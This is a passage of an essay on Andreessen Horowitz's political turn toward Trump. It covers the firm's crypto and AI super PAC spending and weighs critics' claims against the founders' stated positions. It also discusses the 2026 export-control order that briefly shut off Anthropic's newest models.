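Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump on their podcast in July 2024. They objected to the tax and to Biden's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and mergers. Fast Company's *How Biden's AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump* reports that Trump's side had been courting investors by promising hands-off AI regulation. Andreessen, who had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, later told the columnist Ross Douthat that the break had started with young people who "turned on capitalism" and became "some version of radical Marxist". The blog post *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* quotes this and replies that Bernie Sanders, Andreessen's example, mostly wants universal healthcare and well-enforced competition law.

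Trump delivered much of what they had asked for. He repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against Coinbase a month later. Two a16z partners joined the government, Sriram Krishnan as a White House adviser on AI and Scott Kupor as head of the agency that manages the federal workforce.

Other parts of Trump's programme contradict the manifesto. It names the free-trade theorist David Ricardo as one of its patron saints, but Trump imposed the highest American tariffs in about a century. His government also bought a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. He proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, though the Little Tech Agenda had praised long-term government research. Andreessen may not have minded that cut by then, since *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that he had told a private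 group chat the foundation deserved the "bureaucratic death penalty". The two men had said they would ignore everything except technology, but trade and research funding are technology policy by the manifesto's own reasoning.

The same grievances probably led Andreessen to both the manifesto and the endorsement, and the manifesto itself probably didn't cause any of this. His quarrel with the Biden administration over cryptocurrency began before the essay. The endorsement came nine months after it, and a tax proposal came in between.

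### Paying for elections

a16z's first large political investment was in cryptocurrency. It gave more than $40 million to Fairshake, a super PAC that spent over $130 million on the 2024 elections. About $40 million of that went on defeating Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio who was sceptical of the industry. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by eleven, so he did far better than his party's presidential candidate, and he might have lost without Fairshake's advertisements.

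For the 2026 midterms, the firm helped set up Leading the Future, an AI super PAC also backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported raising $125 million by the end of 2025, including tens of millions each from a16z and the Brockman family. The PAC supports a single light national standard for AI in place of separate state laws. There is a good argument for this, because a start-up with ten employees can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order directing his officials to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what Congress had refused.

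The share of its candidates who win is a poor measure of what a super PAC's money buys. A super PAC can improve its record by backing people who were going to win anyway, and it can influence legislation even when it loses a race. Suppose it spends $5 million attacking one legislator, who survives, and 100 others drop their AI bills to avoid the same treatment. Election results would not show this effect, which cost $50,000 per legislator deterred.

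In June 2026 John O'Farrell, a former a16z partner, wrote in *The New York Times* that his Silicon Valley colleagues were using their wealth to shut down debate about regulating AI (summarised in O'Brien 2026). The other side spends money too. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. But O'Farrell is harder to dismiss than most critics, because he knows the firm from the inside and has made money the same way.

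### The order against Anthropic

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company responded the same day by switching both off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. Two weeks later the department allowed selected trusted companies and agencies, including their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

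The administration had been moving in this direction for some time. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a government centre examine their models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* points out that the centre is Biden's AI Safety Institute under a new name, and that the arrangement looks much like the one Democrats set up.

Andreessen knows how export controls can weaken software. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, so Netscape had to sell a weaker version of its browser abroad. The foreign version used 40-bit keys, while the American one used 128-bit keys and so had 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the weaker version in eight days by trying the keys one after another.

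By the manifesto's standard, the June order also caused deaths. If a year's delay causes 6 million deaths, the order's 18 days would have caused about 300,000. The true figure must be far smaller, because other companies' models stayed available. But Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration" leads to deaths, which would include a delay ordered by a president he had supported.

In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Mike Masnick argues that the episode shows the two investors had wanted access to power all along. In 2024 they said they were backing Trump because Biden would hold back powerful models. Trump then held them back more bluntly than Biden ever had, and Masnick heard only "crickets" from the investors. On the July 2024 podcast they had complained that Biden wouldn't meet them, and that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least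 six requests. They were delighted that Trump had given them a three-hour dinner. Masnick also quotes Jason Calacanis, another technology investor, who explained the industry's anger at Biden: "Because Biden didn't return their calls."

"Crickets" is too strong. *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) lists Andreessen among those who responded to the order. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, also describes a long post on X in which Andreessen parodied both sides of the argument over AI regulation, joking that today's regulators would once have banned horse-drawn carriages. The post is weak evidence of what he thought of this order. Masnick's narrower claim, that he could find no sign of either man regretting his choice of president, is safer.

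Horowitz has a better defence than Masnick allows. On the 2024 podcast he said, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." He also approved of Trump's remark that AI was very scary but that America had to beat China. Mythos 5 belongs to a class of models that are exceptionally good at breaking into computers, so Horowitz could argue that regulation is now needed. That would be consistent with his 2024 position, though not with Andreessen's opposition to "any deceleration".

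Calacanis's remarks are weaker evidence than Masnick suggests. He doesn't speak for a16z, and he told his interviewer that he was explaining other people's attitudes rather than his own. People who want access may also care about policy, because they need to meet policymakers to change it. In October 2024 Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would make a large donation in support of Kamala Harris, an old friend, though she was Biden's vice-president. Either friendship or a wish for access explains that decision better than the Little Tech Agenda does.

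The order is a useful test because it forced the two men to choose between the policy they had asked for and the president they had backed. Andreessen joined the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board the same month, which suggests that their relationship with Trump survived. Masnick's theory predicts this, but so does a simpler one, that they still preferred Trump on tax, cryptocurrency and state AI laws and were willing to put up with one bad decision. The order also hit a competitor of OpenAI, in which a16z owns shares. That advantage was short-lived, because the government soon asked OpenAI to limit the release of its own GPT-5.6. Meta was reportedly the only leading American developer to refuse to let officials vet its models, and Andreessen, a Meta director, may have supported the refusal.

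Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's original AI policy at the White House, argued that a supposedly voluntary testing scheme had become a licensing system in which nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. This matters more for start-ups than anyone's motives, because a founder with no connections can read public rules and comply with them. If officials decide case by case instead, a company's best asset is someone who can get the president on the phone. Most of the companies that a16z calls "Little Tech" don't have such a person, but a16z does.
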